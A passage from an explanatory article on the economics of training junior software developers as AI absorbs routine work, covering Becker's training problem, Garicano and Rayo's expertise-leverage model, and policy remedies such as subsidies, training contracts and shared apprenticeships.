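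But every job seeker in the article is a student or graduate, and universities often introduce them to employers. For example, a forestry company that wanted help with AI phoned Georgia Tech, whose staff also invite businesses to job fairs. An employer that finds its first developer this way won't meet self-taught applicants. The article therefore shows that small employers are hiring beginners, but not that they are hiring beginners without degrees. Raymond and Dillon also suggest that smaller employers may hire people whom large companies turn away, but they didn't test this.

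A non-graduate would probably have to approach such companies directly, ideally with a working solution to one of their problems. But a forestry company may have no experienced developer to learn from. Someone who spends two years there will have the paid experience that job advertisements ask for, but perhaps less of the tacit knowledge that employers assume comes with it.

### Why companies train too few beginners

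Training a beginner can be worthwhile for the economy but lose money for the company, because the trained worker can leave. Suppose a company spends $60,000 of its senior developers' time training a beginner, who then produces $40,000 a year more than an untrained person for five years. The extra output is worth $200,000, a net gain of $140,000.

Other employers can see that the developer is now worth more, and offer higher pay. If the company has to raise the developer's salary by $35,000 a year to keep them, it gets only $5,000 a year from the training, or $25,000 over five years. Overall, the company loses $35,000 and the developer gains $175,000.

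Becker's solution is for trainees to accept lower wages. This beginner would have to give up at least $35,000 during training, which few people without savings can do. They could in principle borrow the money, but a bank can't easily tell which trainees will succeed.

Beginners have covered the cost of their training by doing routine work. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes how a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. The firm earns back the cost of training before the lawyer can leave. Junior developers have traditionally done the same by fixing small bugs and writing tests. If AI does the routine work, companies lose the income that covered the training and are hurt more when trainees leave.

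Companies cannot all leave the training of beginners to others. Tracy Camp, who runs the Computing Research Association, has urged technology companies to invest in entry-level staff. She told the Associated Press that, without a change in hiring, "they're not going to have mid-level career people in a few years".

### When apprenticeship survives AI

AI also makes trained people more productive, which raises the value of training them. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo model both effects. AI raises the skill a trainee needs before their work is worth anything, and may raise what a fully trained person can produce. Their *expertise leverage ratio* divides the output of a fully trained person by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. In their model, if the ratio is above $e$ (about 2.72), training is always at least as profitable for the senior as it was before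 AI. Below that, training may collapse.

A simplified version shows where $e$ comes from. A trainee can leave at any time and earn what their current skill is worth, so the senior has to promise enough future learning to make staying worthwhile. Suppose a fully trained person produces $V$ a year and both sides discount the future at a rate $r$. A trainee with $s$ years of training left will stay if their current skill is worth no more than

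$$v=Ve^{-rs}$$

a year. The senior therefore holds back some knowledge until the end and keeps what the trainee produces in the meantime. Over $T$ years, that output is worth $VTe^{-rT}$ in today's money, which is largest when $T=1/r$. On this schedule, the trainee starts out producing $V/e$.

If AI alone produces less than $V/e$, the schedule still works. If it produces more, the senior has to teach the trainee enough to beat AI before getting any useful work from them, and has less knowledge left to trade for labour. With a discount rate of 20% a year, the results look like this:

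| Novice just above AI produces | Fully trained person produces | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 a year | $200,000 a year | 4.0 | 5.0 | $368,000 |
| $100,000 a year | $200,000 a year | 2.0 | 3.5 | $347,000 |
| $150,000 a year | $200,000 a year | 1.3 | 1.4 | $216,000 |
| $100,000 a year | $300,000 a year | 3.0 | 5.0 | $552,000 |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first, but the value of training drops quickly as AI catches up with the trained person. In the last row, AI has improved as much as in the second row, but training is worth more than before because trained people have gained more from AI. Rayo calls this "a race between the two", according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). The cuts in junior hiring suggest that the floor has been rising faster than the ceiling for developers, but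 companies may also be misjudging the ceiling, which takes years to become visible.

In this model, a company gets nothing from self-taught beginners until they can do something AI can't, so they have to reach that point at their own expense. Rayo suggests that universities should bring students to that level by teaching general principles that help them direct AI and judge its output. Self-taught programmers can study the same principles, but they still have to convince an employer that they have learned them.

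### Subsidies, training contracts and shared apprenticeships

Governments could pay companies to train beginners. Garicano points to Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when companies provide certified training. In the earlier example, a subsidy of a little over $35,000 would make training worthwhile for the company and leave a large gain for the economy. But companies would also claim it for beginners they would have trained anyway. If three out of four trainees were in that group, the government would spend about $140,000 for each extra person trained, as much as the training is worth.

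*Unwilling to Train?* reports that many companies in Colombia, which regulates apprenticeships directly, face large training costs, especially in high-skill sectors, and that these costs limit how many apprentices they are willing to take. In the paper's model, expanding apprenticeships would still bring substantial overall benefits, and rules adapted to each sector could achieve similar benefits with less distortion of company sizes. The model simulates a whole economy, and software companies may differ, but the result is evidence against giving every industry the same quota or subsidy.

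Training contracts would make trainees pay for their training later. Kellogg Insight describes one version, in which apprentices accept lower pay for an extended period after their training. A developer who earned $17,500 less a year for two years would cover the $35,000 loss in the example and still be far better off. But a contract that stops people leaving for better pay also stops them leaving a bad employer, and a beginner without a degree is in a weak position to negotiate. Bootcamps tried something similar by lending students their fees and collecting repayments from their later salaries. The regulator that investigated BloomTech found that the company had misled students about the cost of these loans, and banned it from consumer lending.

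Competing companies could also share the cost of apprenticeships, as Garicano suggests, so that the group loses nothing when a trainee moves from one member to another. But a company that stays out can still hire the trainees without paying for their training, so each has a reason not to join. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, has published a proposal for apprenticeships with decent pay and benefits that people could repeat whenever AI disrupted their industry. Companies would share the costs and get work from the apprentices in return. This requires enough useful work for beginners, which AI may be taking away.

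Paying for people's first jobs would be cheaper. A government or charity could fund short programming tasks for beginners and publish detailed reviews, as Pallais did. Hers is the only remedy here tested in a randomised experiment, but she ran it before generative AI existed. A reviewer would now have to watch the beginner work, or question them about it afterwards, for a good review to be as informative. If the total amount of work stayed the same, some of the beginners' gains would come at the expense of other freelancers.
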